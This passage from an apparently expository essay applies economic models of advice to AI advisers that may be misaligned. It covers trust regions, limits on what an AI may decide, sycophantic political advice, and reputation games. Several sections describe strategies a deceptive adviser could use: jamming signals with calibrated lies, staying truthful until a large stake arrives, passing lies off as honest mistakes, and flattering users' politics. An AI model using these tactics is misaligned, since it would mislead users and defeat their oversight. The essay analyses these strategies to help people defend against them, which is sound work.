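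Suppose a good reform is worth 1 to the lawmaker and a bad one −3, so that adopting a reform breaks even when it has a 75 percent chance of being good. Without advice, the lawmaker keeps the status quo and gets 0. With advice, the think tank recommends reform 1 a third of the time and is always right when it does, which gives the lawmaker an expected gain of 1/3. A recommendation of reform 2 leaves the lawmaker indifferent between that reform and the status quo, so the whole gain comes from the recommendation that goes against the think tank's known preference.

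This equilibrium requires each side to randomise in exact proportions while indifferent, the kind of behaviour sceptics call fragile. Two of Lipnowski and Ravid's other examples need less delicate balancing. A broker who earns a fee on every trade wants the investor to trade, but gains as much from a purchase as from a sale of the same size. If the investor's current holding is right on average, the broker can credibly say whether the ideal holding is above or below the cutoff at which either answer leads to a trade of the same size. A seller who earns the same from any of several products can credibly name the best one. An AI shopping assistant on a flat commission would be in the seller's position, and one with a higher commission on some products would be closer to the think tank's.

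### Advice that the listener cannot correct

In the dose example, a patient who learns the adviser's favourite dose can work out her own by subtracting b, so the adviser has to be vague. Aybas and Callander argue that real expertise is seldom like this. A doctor knows many things that the patient doesn't, so a patient who learns which treatment the doctor prefers for her still doesn't know which one she would choose with the doctor's knowledge.

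In this model, a listener chooses an action from a continuous range. She wants its outcome to be 0, and the adviser wants it to be b. The outcome of the status quo, action 0, is worse for her than b. The outcomes of the other actions follow a Brownian motion, a continuous random path. On average the outcome falls by |μ| for each unit of action, and its variance grows by σ² per unit. The adviser sees the whole path, but the listener knows only the status quo outcome and the rates |μ| and σ².

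The adviser recommends the smallest action that produces b. The listener then knows that every smaller action is worse for her. Some larger action would be better, but she doesn't know which. If she goes further by a distance d, her expected loss is

(b − |μ|d)² + σ²d

compared with b² if she follows the recommendation. For a small d, the change gains her about 2b|μ|d and costs her σ²d in added risk. She therefore accepts the recommendation if b is no more than σ²/(2|μ|). Suppose |μ| and σ² are both 1 and b is 0.3. Following the advice costs her 0.09, and going 0.1 further would cost 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14.

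The listener keeps the right to decide but loses b², the same as if she had delegated. This equilibrium also passes the neologism test, because the adviser already gets exactly the outcome it wants and has nothing to gain from a new statement.

The equilibrium can hold with a larger bias when the range of actions is limited. Then there may be no action that produces b, so the adviser recommends the one that comes closest, which is also the best available action for the listener. Because she can't tell whether any action produces b, she has an extra reason not to go further than the recommendation. But the range must be short enough, and the equilibrium fails once the outcome the adviser wants is no better for the listener than the status quo.

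This model probably describes a request for a treatment plan or a piece of software better than the dose example does, since a user can seldom work out her own preferred plan from the adviser's. The result should only partly reassure her. The advice is precise because she cannot correct its bias, and she is right to follow it only if she knows the bias is small enough.

### How much agreement is enough

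When the listener has only two actions, advice can influence the choice only if, for each action, there is at least one state in which both parties prefer it. The adviser that says "A" whenever A is right and in 40 percent of the cases where B is right would meet this condition if it preferred B in the other 60 percent, perhaps because A would do enough harm in those cases to embarrass its sponsor. Its behaviour would then be an equilibrium, and the patient would follow whichever recommendation it gave.

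Agreement in some states does not guarantee that advice will work. Suppose the patient starts out only 30 percent confident in A, and the adviser prefers A in 60 percent of the cases where B is right. Hearing "A" raises her confidence only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.42), or about 42 percent, so she takes B whatever the adviser recommends. Kamada and Siththaranjan proved that, with two actions, advice is certain to work for every prior and every strength of preference only if the parties agree in every state. They also showed that if advice can influence the listener at all, there is an equilibrium in which she does what the adviser prefers in every state, so her choice is whether to follow the advice or ignore it.

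With three or more actions, some communication can survive even when the adviser and the listener rank the actions in opposite orders in every state. Kamada and Siththaranjan call such preferences perfectly misaligned. This definition concerns only rankings, whereas strictly opposed payoffs also require every gain to one party to be an equal loss to the other.

The difference explains how both sides gained from communication in the game with a compromise action. The table gives the adviser's payoff first and the listener's second.

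| State | Probability | Action L | Action C | Action R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¼ | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| 2 | ½ | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | ¼ | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |

The adviser and the listener rank the three actions in opposite order in every row. But a coin flip between L and R gives each of them 2 on average, so both prefer the coin flip to C in state 1 and C to the coin flip in state 3. The adviser can send one message in state 1 and another in state 3, choosing between them at random in state 2. The listener flips the coin after the first message and takes C after the second. If their payoffs in each row added up to the same total whichever action the listener took, they could never both prefer C to the coin flip.

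Kamada and Siththaranjan proved that communication under perfect misalignment is always imprecise. In any informative equilibrium, the adviser uses each message in at least two states, and the listener randomises after at least one message.

In *Communication and Common Interest* (2013), Peter Godfrey-Smith and Manolo Martínez used a computer to sample a large number of sender-receiver games, and measured common interest by how closely the two players' rankings of the actions agreed. Games with no common interest rarely had an informative equilibrium, but the share of games that had one rose steadily as common interest increased. These results suggest that informative advice without common interest is an exception, and that a little common interest often makes a difference. They do not give the probability that a particular AI adviser is informative, because developers do not pick a system's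 incentives at random.

### Advice that tilts towards the listener's politics

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI whose bias depends on the user it is talking to, rather than on its own stake in the decision as in the models so far. The AI has more information than the user about some fact that matters to her. Its payoff rises with its accuracy and with how well off she believes herself to be. If she supports a tariff and asks whether it raised wages, the AI has an incentive to tilt its answer towards yes.

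A simpler model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is a useful starting point. Two users lean in opposite directions, and their prior estimates of some quantity differ by Δμ. The AI shifts its message to each user by β in the direction that user leans, while the users expect a shift of β̂. If w is the weight they give to the AI's evidence, advice changes the gap between their choices by

w × [2(β − β̂) − Δμ]

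Users who expect the right amount of flattery subtract it, and their choices move closer together by wΔμ. Users who underestimate it treat the excess as evidence for their own side. Suppose the prior estimates are 1 and −1, w is ½ and the users expect no flattery. The gap between their choices then shrinks by 0.4 instead of 1 if β is 0.6, and grows by 0.5 if β is 1.5.

In that model, flattery does not harm a user who expects it. In Egorov and Sonin's model it does, because the AI also makes its messages less responsive to the facts. A sophisticated user can filter out the predictable political tilt, but she cannot recover information that the AI left out, so she still learns less than she would from an AI that cared only about accuracy. A user who underestimates the AI's incentive to flatter her treats the tilt as evidence, so her political preferences distort her factual beliefs, which can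 lead to polarisation.

Better-informed users receive more informative and less slanted advice, probably because they put less weight on the AI's message. A slanted answer barely changes what they believe, so the AI would lose accuracy and gain almost nothing. Users who know little are easier to please, so they get worse advice on the questions where they most need it.

Users who understand the AI's incentives do not necessarily get better advice. Egorov and Sonin find that greater sophistication can help people interpret messages better while making the messages themselves worse.

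In their model, distortion is smaller when a user's political preferences and prior beliefs coincide, and it does the most damage when they diverge. This differs from the usual picture of an echo chamber, in which distortion is worst for people whose beliefs already fit their politics. The pattern arises plausibly because the AI has little to gain by moving someone who already believes what she would like to believe, and more to gain by moving a supporter of the tariff who suspects that it lowered wages.

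Egorov and Sonin use this difference to measure how much an AI's advice depends on the truth. A researcher can vary a user's stated political preferences independently of her stated beliefs and compare the answers. For the tariff, the researcher would ask the same question as a supporter who expects good news, a supporter who expects bad news, and an opponent with each expectation. The method works even though the researcher cannot change what the tariff did to wages.

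## The view that a probably aligned adviser deserves limited trust

In most of the models so far, the patient knows what her adviser wants, but someone who consults an AI system rarely knows this. She may think it is probably aligned but have no idea what it would do if it weren't. Economists and philosophers have worked out how far she should rely on such an adviser. In most of their answers, she can use its advice but should limit how much harm bad advice could do. How strict the limits should be depends on the alignment probability α, how serious a mistake would be and what she knows without the adviser.

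### An adviser that is truthful with probability α

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study an adviser that truthfully reports what it believes with probability α. With probability 1 − α it is misaligned and may say anything. The listener knows α and knows how good the adviser's information is, but she has no theory of how a misaligned adviser behaves. She therefore judges each possible way of responding to advice by the sum

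α × (her expected payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (the lowest expected payoff that any pattern of messages could give her)

and chooses the response that makes this sum largest. The result is a guarantee. If the misaligned adviser only flatters her, or leans towards a sponsor's product, she does at least as well as the sum says. This avoids the weakest premise in the sceptics' argument, that the AI really does want her to choose wrongly. The listener doesn't have to believe that, only to be unable to rule it out.

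In the example of the two treatments, a patient who follows every recommendation is right whenever the adviser is truthful and, in the worst case, wrong whenever it isn't. Her chance of being right is therefore at least α if she follows the advice and ½ if she ignores it, so she should follow it if α is above ½.

If α is below ½ and a misaligned adviser always lies, she gains by doing the opposite of what she hears. With α at 0.3, the opposite treatment would be right 70 percent of the time. But if the misaligned adviser lied only five times out of seven, the advice would be right exactly half the time overall (0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5), and she would gain nothing by following or reversing it. Dworczak and Smolin describe this as jamming the truthful adviser's signal.

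### The trust region

An adviser can report a probability, such as a 95 percent chance that a patient is ill, instead of just saying "A" or "B". Dworczak and Smolin's main theorem is that every optimal way of responding to such reports is equivalent to using a trust region, which is a connected set of beliefs that the listener is willing to accept. She takes a reported belief inside the region at face value and combines it with her own information by Bayes' rule. If the reported belief lies outside the region, she acts as if the adviser had reported the closest belief on the boundary.

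"Closest" has an exact meaning here. Let U(m) be the best expected payoff she can get when m is the correct belief. If she acts on a different belief m′, she loses

D(m, m′) = U(m) − U(m′) − ∇U(m′) · (m − m′)

where ∇U is the gradient of U. Mathematicians call this quantity a Bregman distance. The listener replaces an extreme report m with the trusted belief m′ that would cost her least if m were true after all. The misaligned adviser does the reverse and picks the trusted belief that would cost her most.

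Dworczak and Smolin's medical example has a simple solution. A doctor must decide whether to order further tests for a patient who is equally likely to be ill or healthy. An interview gives her one estimate of the chance of illness, and an AI that reads an X-ray has another. The two sources are independent given the patient's condition, and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. She gets 1 for testing an ill patient or sparing a healthy one, and 0 otherwise. For α above ½, the trust region runs from μ to 1 − μ, where

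μ = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / (2α)

If α is ½ or less, the region shrinks to the prior of 0.5 and she ignores the AI. The region runs from 0.45 to 0.55 when α is 0.6, from 0.36 to 0.64 when α is 0.75, and from 0.08 to 0.92 when α is 0.99.

Suppose α is 0.75 and the AI reports a 95 percent chance of illness. If the doctor took the report at face value, she would order tests unless her own estimate was below 5 percent. Since she treats the report as 64 percent, she orders them unless her own estimate is below 36 percent. The table shows how often she decides correctly under three policies.

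| How the doctor treats the AI's reports | Truthful AI | Worst-case AI | Guarantee if α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Takes all of them at face value | 83.3% | 25% | 68.8% |
| Moves them into the range 0.36–0.64 | 80.2% | 66.1% | 76.7% |

Complete trust is worse than no trust, even though the AI is truthful three times out of four. The trust region lowers accuracy by about three points when the AI is truthful, but it removes most of the damage a misaligned AI could do. The net gain over ignoring the AI is still small, at less than two points.

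Extreme reports get the least trust because they would otherwise have the most influence and so be the most useful to a misaligned adviser. Here the doctor learns exactly what the AI believes when its belief is moderate, but she can't tell one very confident report from another. In the dose example, by contrast, a known bias makes the adviser vague across the whole scale.

The region need not be symmetric. If finding an ill patient matters more to the doctor than sparing a healthy one, the region shifts upwards. She then accepts higher reports and becomes more suspicious of reassuring ones, because new information changes her decision less when she already thinks illness is likely.

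### Why the listener does not have to commit

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the doctor can use a rule such as "treat 95 percent as 64 percent" without committing to it in advance. Her gain is the misaligned adviser's loss, and in such a game the best payoff she can guarantee by choosing her rule first equals the payoff she would get if she knew the misaligned adviser's strategy and responded to it. They prove this for cases where the adviser's possible beliefs and the listener's possible private information are finite in number, and separately for a class of problems with two states.

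In the medical example, the misaligned AI sends reports above 0.64 when it thinks illness less likely than not, and it can spread these lies so that every such report deserves the same credence. About 44 percent of all reports of 0.95 then come from the misaligned AI, which on average believes the chance of illness to be 25 percent when it sends them. The doctor's correct posterior, before she adds her own information, is

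0.56 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.25 ≈ 0.64

Bayes' rule therefore gives the same number as the trust region. Only the truthful AI sends reports between 0.36 and 0.64, so she has no reason to alter them. Following the trust region is her best response once she has heard a report.

This makes listening easier to sustain than the delegation in the dose example, where the patient had to give up her power to change the dose. But listening requires her to reason correctly about an adviser she may never have caught lying. Dworczak and Smolin recommend that organisations write down in advance how they will turn a system's outputs into actions, instead of judging its trustworthiness case by case. A tired doctor reading a confidently worded report may well need such a rule, even though a perfect reasoner would not need one under their theorem.

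### How likely alignment must be

With more than two possible answers, advice can be worth following even from an adviser that is probably misaligned. Suppose there are N equally likely states and the listener gets 1 for guessing the right one and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the adviser gives an expected payoff of 1/N. Following it gives at least α, the probability that the adviser is aligned, because a misaligned adviser can do no worse than always name a wrong state. If there are ten possible diagnoses and α is 0.2, following the advice raises the listener's chance of being right from 10 percent to at least 20 percent.

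Jamming fails here because the misaligned adviser has too many false answers to make credible. To make "diagnosis 3" uninformative, it must make diagnosis 3 correct in only one in ten (1/N) of the cases where the listener hears that message. The truthful adviser alone makes it correct in a share α of those cases, so jamming is impossible once α exceeds 1/N.

Dworczak and Smolin generalise this to advisers with imperfect information. Each such adviser has a threshold probability of alignment above which no misaligned behaviour can make its messages completely uninformative. This threshold always lies between 1/N and ½. If the adviser can hold K different beliefs and they are linearly independent, the threshold is exactly 1/K. With two states, it is always ½.

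These thresholds show when the listener learns something. What she learns helps her in any decision problem where every change in her beliefs would improve her choice at least slightly. This is true of the doctor because her own estimate can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so even the smallest change the AI makes to her beliefs will change her decision for some patients.

Many high-stakes decisions are different. Suppose the listener can act or abstain, and before any advice acting is equally likely to be right or wrong. A right act pays 1, a wrong one costs L, and abstaining pays 0. If she acts whenever the adviser tells her to, the worst case gives her α − (1 − α)L each time she acts. This is positive only if

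α > L / (1 + L)

If L is 99, α must exceed 0.99. An adviser that is 90 percent likely to be truthful raises her confidence from 50 to 90 percent, but this doesn't help her because she needs 99 percent confidence before she acts. The 0.99 threshold is consistent with the theorem about one half because the theorem assumes that every piece of information is valuable, while here information is valuable only if it takes her past 99 percent.

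Having many options does not help either. If one of a hundred acts was right and each of the others meant a loss of 99, she would still need α above 0.99.

Dworczak and Smolin give a general formula for the threshold when the listener has two actions and no information of her own. It uses the average gain she would get by acting only when the adviser's true belief favoured it, and the average loss she would take by acting only when that belief was against it. The threshold is the larger of these averages divided by their sum, so it is never below ½, and it equals ½ when the averages are equal. Above the threshold she should follow all the adviser's recommendations, and below it none of them. In the example with L at 99, the threshold would be ½ if, before any advice, acting had a 99 percent chance of being right, because 0.99 × 1 = 0.01 × 99. So the same adviser can be worth following when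 she is undecided at the start and useless when the default is clearly better.

Independent evidence can make an adviser useful even when its advice is not reliable enough to act on alone. Suppose α is 0.9, L is 99, and the listener also has a test that is right 95 percent of the time whatever the adviser says. She needs odds of more than 99 to 1 to act, but the adviser alone gives her 9 to 1 and the test alone gives her 19 to 1. When both tell her to act, the odds are 9 × 19, or 171 to 1. Acting only when they agree guarantees her an average of 0.18, compared with 0 from either source alone. This works only if a misaligned adviser cannot influence the test, which rules out using a second copy of the same model.

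### Limiting what the AI can decide

Dworczak and Smolin's listener protects herself by how she responds to a report. *Friend or Foe*, by Fudenberg and Liang, considers someone who sets limits before the AI produces anything. In their original example, a treatment works for 40 percent of a population, and a misaligned AI could name the wrong group without contradicting that known rate. The payoff is 0.4 at best, −0.6 at worst and 0 for treating nobody. If the best case has weight α and the worst case 1 − α, using the AI is worthwhile only if α exceeds 0.6.

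In the June 2026 version, Fudenberg and Liang let the decision maker fix the share of people to be treated and let the AI choose whom to treat. If this share is 40 percent, the best case is still 0.4, because a helpful AI treats exactly those who need it. The worst case improves to −0.4, because a harmful AI can no longer treat all of the 60 percent who don't need treatment. Using the AI now requires α to exceed only 0.5. The rule is also easy to enforce, since a hospital can count how many patients it treated without understanding why the AI picked them.

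Varying the share gives different combinations of best and worst cases, and Fudenberg and Liang call the undominated ones the risk-reward frontier. If the AI may use any information about the patients, the frontier is a straight line with a slope of −1, so each unit of improvement in the best case worsens the worst case by one unit. A decision maker should therefore use the AI fully if they put less than half the weight on the worst case, and not at all if they put more than half on it. Limits on numbers alone cannot improve this trade-off.

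Limiting the AI's information can help. Suppose the treatment works for 4/9 of a group, and the decision maker puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best. If the AI may use any information and treats 4/9 of the group, the best case is worth 4/9 and the worst −4/9, for a weighted value of −1/9. Now suppose the decision maker gives the AI only information that can show that someone will certainly benefit, but can never show that someone's chance of benefiting is below 1/3. Calculating the new weighted value takes three steps.

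1. In the best case, the information identifies 1/6 of the group as certain to benefit and leaves everyone else with a chance of 1/3. This is consistent with the known rate, since 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9. The decision maker therefore sets the share to be treated at 1/6, and the payoff is 1/6.
2. In the worst case, the AI treats people with the lowest chance of benefiting that the information allows. A third of them still benefit, so the payoff is 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18.
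3. The weighted value is 3/8 × 1/6 − 5/8 × 1/18 = 1/36, which is better than the 0 from not using the AI.

The gain in the best case is now three times the loss in the worst, so using the AI would be worthwhile for anyone who put more than 1/4 weight on the best case. However, the largest possible gain is smaller, at 1/6 instead of 4/9.

The restriction works because it withholds only one kind of information. When most people in a group would not benefit from the treatment, the AI needs to identify the few who would. Information that identifies people the treatment would certainly harm adds less to what a helpful AI can achieve, and it lets a harmful AI select exactly those people for treatment. When most people in a group would benefit, the AI should instead be able to identify clear harm but not clear benefit.

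Fudenberg and Liang also show which groups to hand over to the AI. They consider three age groups in which the treatment works for 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients. As the decision maker becomes more cautious, they should take back the group at 1/10 first, then the one at 7/10, and last the one at 4/9. The groups farthest from ½, the rate at which treating everyone and treating nobody are equally good, go first because the default decision is already right for more of their patients, which leaves the AI fewer decisions to improve and more that it could make worse.

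The 2025 version of Fudenberg and Liang includes a simpler way to limit the harm a misaligned AI can cause. If only a quarter of a population needs treatment, the decision maker can give the AI a single attribute that separates 1 percent of people from the rest. The AI cannot plausibly claim that most of the other 99 percent need treatment, because that would contradict the known rate, so it can cause at most 1 percent of people to be treated wrongly.

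To set any of these limits, somebody must know from past outcomes how often the treatment works in each group and how much the permitted information could reveal. Fudenberg and Liang let the decision maker choose the bounds on information freely, and leave open how to derive them from actual data. Deriving them would be difficult for a scan or a page of clinical notes. There is also no known success rate to start from when the question is whether life without awareness is good for a patient.

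The weight on the worst case is also not quite the probability of misalignment, 1 − α. In Fudenberg and Liang's worst case, the AI is harmful and the unknown relationship between patients' attributes and their needs is as unfavourable as it could be. Using 1 − α as the weight would therefore assume that this relationship is always that unfavourable when the AI is misaligned.

### Misalignment, accuracy and reach

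Planning for the worst case may be too pessimistic when the listener has some idea of what a misaligned AI might want. People let investment advisers make decisions for them, even though they would prefer not to pay the fees, because the advisers know more than they do. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat delegation to an AI the same way. They weigh how far the AI's values differ from the person's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the options it has that the person lacks.

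In their examples, Alice can open a box or leave it shut, and Bob can decide for her. Opening the box gives Alice one of several equally likely amounts, and leaving it shut gives her nothing. Bob first sees one amount that is not in the box, so he knows more than Alice, but he values outcomes differently. For the first box, his payoff from opening it is shifted by a constant that is equally likely to be +4 or −3. For the second, he values any gain or loss at the square root of its size, so a loss of 400 counts as a loss of 20 and a gain of 225 as a gain of 15. The table gives Alice's average payoff before any fee.

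| Amounts in the box | Alice decides | Bob decides with Alice's values | Bob decides with his own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5, 3, 8 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.92 |
| −400, 25, 100, 225 | 0 | 29.17 | 22.92 |

For the first box, the difference in values costs Alice more than Bob's knowledge is worth, and she should decide for herself. For the second, he sometimes opens the box when she wouldn't want him to, but she still gains by letting him decide. (Herrmann and colleagues have her pay Bob $50 for the second box and conclude that she should still delegate. On their own figures he earns her only about $23, so that fee is too high.)

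Reach can matter even if Bob knows no more than Alice and wants the same things. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to those three and two better ones. Her average payoff is 0.67 if she decides and 1.9 if he does, so she could pay him anything less than 1.23 and still gain. But reach can also make delegation worse. An AI may have options that no person has, such as sophisticated manipulation, and having more options lets a misaligned AI do more damage.

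Herrmann and colleagues distinguish delegating every decision to an AI, which requires almost complete agreement with it, from delegating a particular kind of decision, which requires much less. Under some assumptions about the range of possible acts, they prove that delegating everything is rational only if the AI would share every strict preference between two acts that the person would have after learning its beliefs and values. In their example of limited delegation, someone faces an unknown bet on rain and thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent. Her agent will put it at 60 percent if it is going to rain and at 40 percent if it isn't. She should let the agent decide because it never does worse than she would have done alone, even though it will turn down some bets that she would accept if she knew its estimate.

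This approach doesn't assume the worst case, but it requires more information from the person. Dworczak and Smolin's listener needs one number for alignment, α, whereas Alice needs a probability for each set of values that Bob might have. For a new AI system, these probabilities would be even harder to justify than α.

### Where α would come from

The main objection to this view is that nobody knows α. Dworczak and Smolin assume that the listener does. She could make a rough estimate for human advisers, for example from the share of brokers whom regulators have caught cheating their clients. An AI system offers no such population, because one model may advise millions of people and, if it is misaligned, may be misaligned for all of them at once. Its alignment may also vary by subject, since a medical model could be truthful about doses but biased about its maker's drugs.

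High stakes make the problem worse because they require a more precise estimate of α. If a wrong act loses 99 and a right one gains 1, following the advice gives an expected payoff of −1 per act when α is 0.98 and +0.5 when α is 0.995. Hardly anyone could claim to tell these probabilities apart by judgement. To show by testing, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100 answers are untruthful would take 299 randomly chosen answers, all of them truthful. This calculation also assumes that each answer is an independent draw, which is false if a misaligned model behaves well until it has a reason not to. It is also an open question whether answers that people can check are evidence about those they can't.

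One reply is that the listener rarely needs to know the exact value of α. A truthful adviser is never worse for her than the worst case, so any policy's guarantee rises with α, and she can safely use a figure she is confident is too low. Often she only needs to know whether α is above a threshold. Someone choosing among ten diagnoses with equal stakes can follow an AI that she thinks is at least 20 percent likely to be truthful. Someone facing a loss of 99 can decline to act without settling whether α is 0.7 or 0.9.

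A trust region also reduces the harm from errors in α. Suppose the doctor believes that α is 0.75 and accepts reports between 0.36 and 0.64, but α is really 0.6. Her guarantee is then 74.6 percent, barely below the 75 percent she would get alone. Her guarantee would be 60 percent if she took every report at face value. In this example, limited trust beats ignoring the AI once α is above about 0.63, while full trust does so only above about 0.86. So uncertainty about α is a reason to limit trust more tightly, but not always a reason to give it up. The reply is weaker for decisions with only two actions and no other evidence, because the best policy is then either to trust the AI fully or to ignore it, and a small error in α can lead to the wrong choice.

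The α in Dworczak and Smolin's model can also be read as a preference rather than an estimate. Their objective resembles a rule the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 for decisions where the odds are unknown, which is to maximise a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Fudenberg and Liang use the same rule and treat the weight as a matter of the decision maker's preferences. On this reading nobody has to measure α, but the thresholds then show what a person should do given how cautious or bold they are, not whether a given AI has earned their trust. Two people could reach opposite decisions about the same system, and no evidence about it would show that either was wrong.

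The remaining possibility is to learn from experience. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating delegation as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards and gradually favours the one that has done better. Here the options are deciding alone and letting the AI decide. In their preliminary simulations, a standard method for such problems settled on the better option. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because even one mistake may be unacceptable. Fudenberg and Liang leave such learning to future work, and note that using an AI early would reveal something about its alignment but risk early harm.

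The method also needs a reward that somebody can observe. The family deciding whether to prolong a life without awareness is choosing between two answers, so if mistakes in either direction are equally bad, α only has to exceed one half for them to follow the advice. They can apply that threshold without ever learning the right answer. But they can't revise their estimate of α by asking more questions of the same kind, because they never find out whether the answers were right.

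## The view that reputation keeps an adviser honest

A listener who sees how earlier advice turned out can revise α, so an adviser that wants her to keep listening has a reason to tell the truth. On this view, the adviser need not be aligned as long as it values its future influence. Economists have worked out when this incentive is enough to keep an adviser honest. They have also found that concern for reputation can make advice worse, even when the adviser is aligned.

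### Credibility saved for a large stake

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser is either a friend, which shares her interests and tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests oppose hers. They meet repeatedly, and after each round she sees whether the advice was true. An adviser becomes credible by being accurate repeatedly, so even an enemy may tell the truth until it can gain more by exploiting her trust than by keeping it. Sobel offered this as a reason why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts.

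Suppose the patient chooses between two treatments three times, with stakes of 1, 1 and 10. She gets the stake if she chooses correctly, and an enemy adviser gets it if she doesn't. She starts with α at 0.8. If she catches the adviser lying, she ignores its advice from then on and is right half the time, which gives the enemy half of the remaining stakes on average. The enemy can compare three plans.

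- Lie in round 1: 1 + ½ + 5 = 6.5
- Tell the truth once, then lie in round 2: 0 + 1 + 5 = 6
- Tell the truth twice, then lie in round 3: 0 + 0 + 10 = 10

It waits for round 3, as it would for any final stake above 3. The patient therefore gets two correct answers whichever adviser she has. She can't learn from them which one it is, so α is still 0.8 when she enters round 3, the round that matters most.

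| Situation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Patient's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| She never sees outcomes, and an enemy always lies | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 | 9.6 |
| She sees outcomes, and an enemy waits for round 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| She sees outcomes, but an enemy lies from the start | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9 | 10.7 |

Most of her gain comes from her initial trust, and the enemy's concern for its reputation adds only 0.4. She would do better with an impatient enemy, because it would lie early about something small and expose itself before the large decision. She would also do better if the same total stake were split evenly into three stakes of 4. The enemy would then gain most by lying at once, and her expected total would be 10.4.

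Reputation helps more when she would not otherwise listen. If α starts at 0.4, she gains nothing from advice if she never sees the outcomes. If she does see them, the enemy tells the truth two thirds of the time in round 1, and a true answer raises α to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × ⅔) = 0.5. The enemy then tells the truth in round 2 and lies in round 3, where she is indifferent between following and ignoring the advice and follows it 65 percent of the time. Her expected total is 6.7 instead of 6, and the whole gain comes from the two small decisions.

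These figures give only limited support to testing a new adviser on small decisions before larger ones. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find that stakes should grow when the possible conflict is large, but in their model the listener's bias is hidden, not the adviser's. The adviser tells the listener the truth as long as she has acted on it without bias. If her possible bias b is above ½, the stakes grow by a factor of 4b² each round, so that a biased listener always has enough to lose later. Their adviser would rather inform a biased listener than expose her, whereas the patient gains a great deal from exposing an enemy before round 3.

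### Lies that pass as honest mistakes

A single lie ends an opportunistic adviser's influence only if honest advisers never err. In Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (1992), the adviser's information is noisy, as it is for a financial guru who predicts prices. The public cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake, so the opportunist can mislead it repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

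Suppose every adviser reads the evidence correctly 80 percent of the time. An honest adviser is then wrong in 20 percent of cases, and one that always reports the opposite of what it believes is wrong in 80 percent. If α, the listener's probability that the adviser is honest, starts at 0.8, a single wrong answer lowers it only to 0.5. A misaligned adviser that instead reverses its answers at random half the time is wrong in 50 percent of cases. If the listener knows that the misaligned type behaves this way, a wrong answer lowers α from 0.8 to about 0.62, and a right answer after that raises it to about 0.72.

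Benabou and Laroque conclude that where truthfulness is hard to verify, the law may have to restrict insider trading. That would remove the motive to lie instead of relying on the fear of exposure. For AI advice, the comparable measure would be to forbid the maker of a medical model to profit from the model's recommendations.

### An aligned adviser that lies to look unbiased

In these models the friend tells the truth. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) let the friend choose what to say and found that an adviser with exactly the listener's preferences may lie to her. In the paper's opening example, a social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. Saying so would make a policy maker more likely to think the scientist is racist and to discount everything the scientist said later. The scientist therefore recommends affirmative action,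 and the policy maker learns little from the recommendation because she understands this motive.

The formal model has two rounds. In one of Morris's interpretations, an investor decides how much to put into an asset. A good adviser wants what the investor wants, while a bad one wants to sell the asset and always wants more invested. Both kinds of adviser have noisy information, and the investor sees how the asset performed after each round. In the second round, neither kind has a reputation to protect, so the good adviser tells the truth and the bad one always says "buy". The investor responds more strongly to "buy" when the adviser has a better reputation, so both kinds care about their reputation in the first round.

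In any informative equilibrium, the bad adviser says "buy" more often than the good one, so saying "buy" makes an adviser look bad even when it is correct. Suppose α is 0.8, the adviser's information is right 75 percent of the time, a good adviser reports it truthfully, and a bad one always says "buy". Bayes' rule then gives these reputations.

| Advice | How the asset performed | New α |
|---|---|---|
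| "Buy" | Well | 0.75 |
| "Buy" | Badly | 0.50 |
| "Don't buy" | Well or badly | 1 |

A good adviser who believes the asset will do well has to choose between helping the investor now and being believed later. With these numbers and Morris's payoffs (the listener loses the square of her error), lying is the better choice once the later decision matters about 34 times as much as the current one. If the later decision matters enough, round 1 has no informative equilibrium. The attempt to look unbiased fails because, once good advisers also avoid "buy", avoiding it no longer distinguishes them from biased ones.

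An AI system that expects to answer thousands more questions could give a lot of weight to its future reputation. A medical model suspected of favouring its maker's drugs might then avoid recommending them, even to patients who need them. But Morris found that a longer relationship has mixed effects, because an adviser that keeps telling the truth would eventually earn a good reputation anyway.

Reputation also has benefits in this model, because it can make the bad adviser less biased in round 1 and lets the listener learn which type of adviser she has before round 2. Morris shows that these benefits can either outweigh the loss of honest advice or fall short of it. If the current decision matters more than the later one, the good adviser can tell the truth throughout and the listener gains.

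The result depends on what kind of misalignment the listener fears. A strictly opposed adviser, like Sobel's enemy, has no favourite answer, so a truthful adviser doesn't damage its reputation by giving any particular one. The problem arises when the listener suspects a bias in a known direction, and it is smaller if the good adviser values telling the truth for its own sake, whether or not anyone believes it. This is an argument for training an AI system to value honesty itself, as well as good outcomes for its users.

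### An expert that says what the listener expects

An adviser may care about looking able instead of looking aligned. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert that has no stake in the listener's decision and wants only to seem well informed. The listener later sees the truth, compares it with the advice and updates her opinion of the expert's ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the expert almost never reports everything it knows, even though this comparison seems to reward accuracy.

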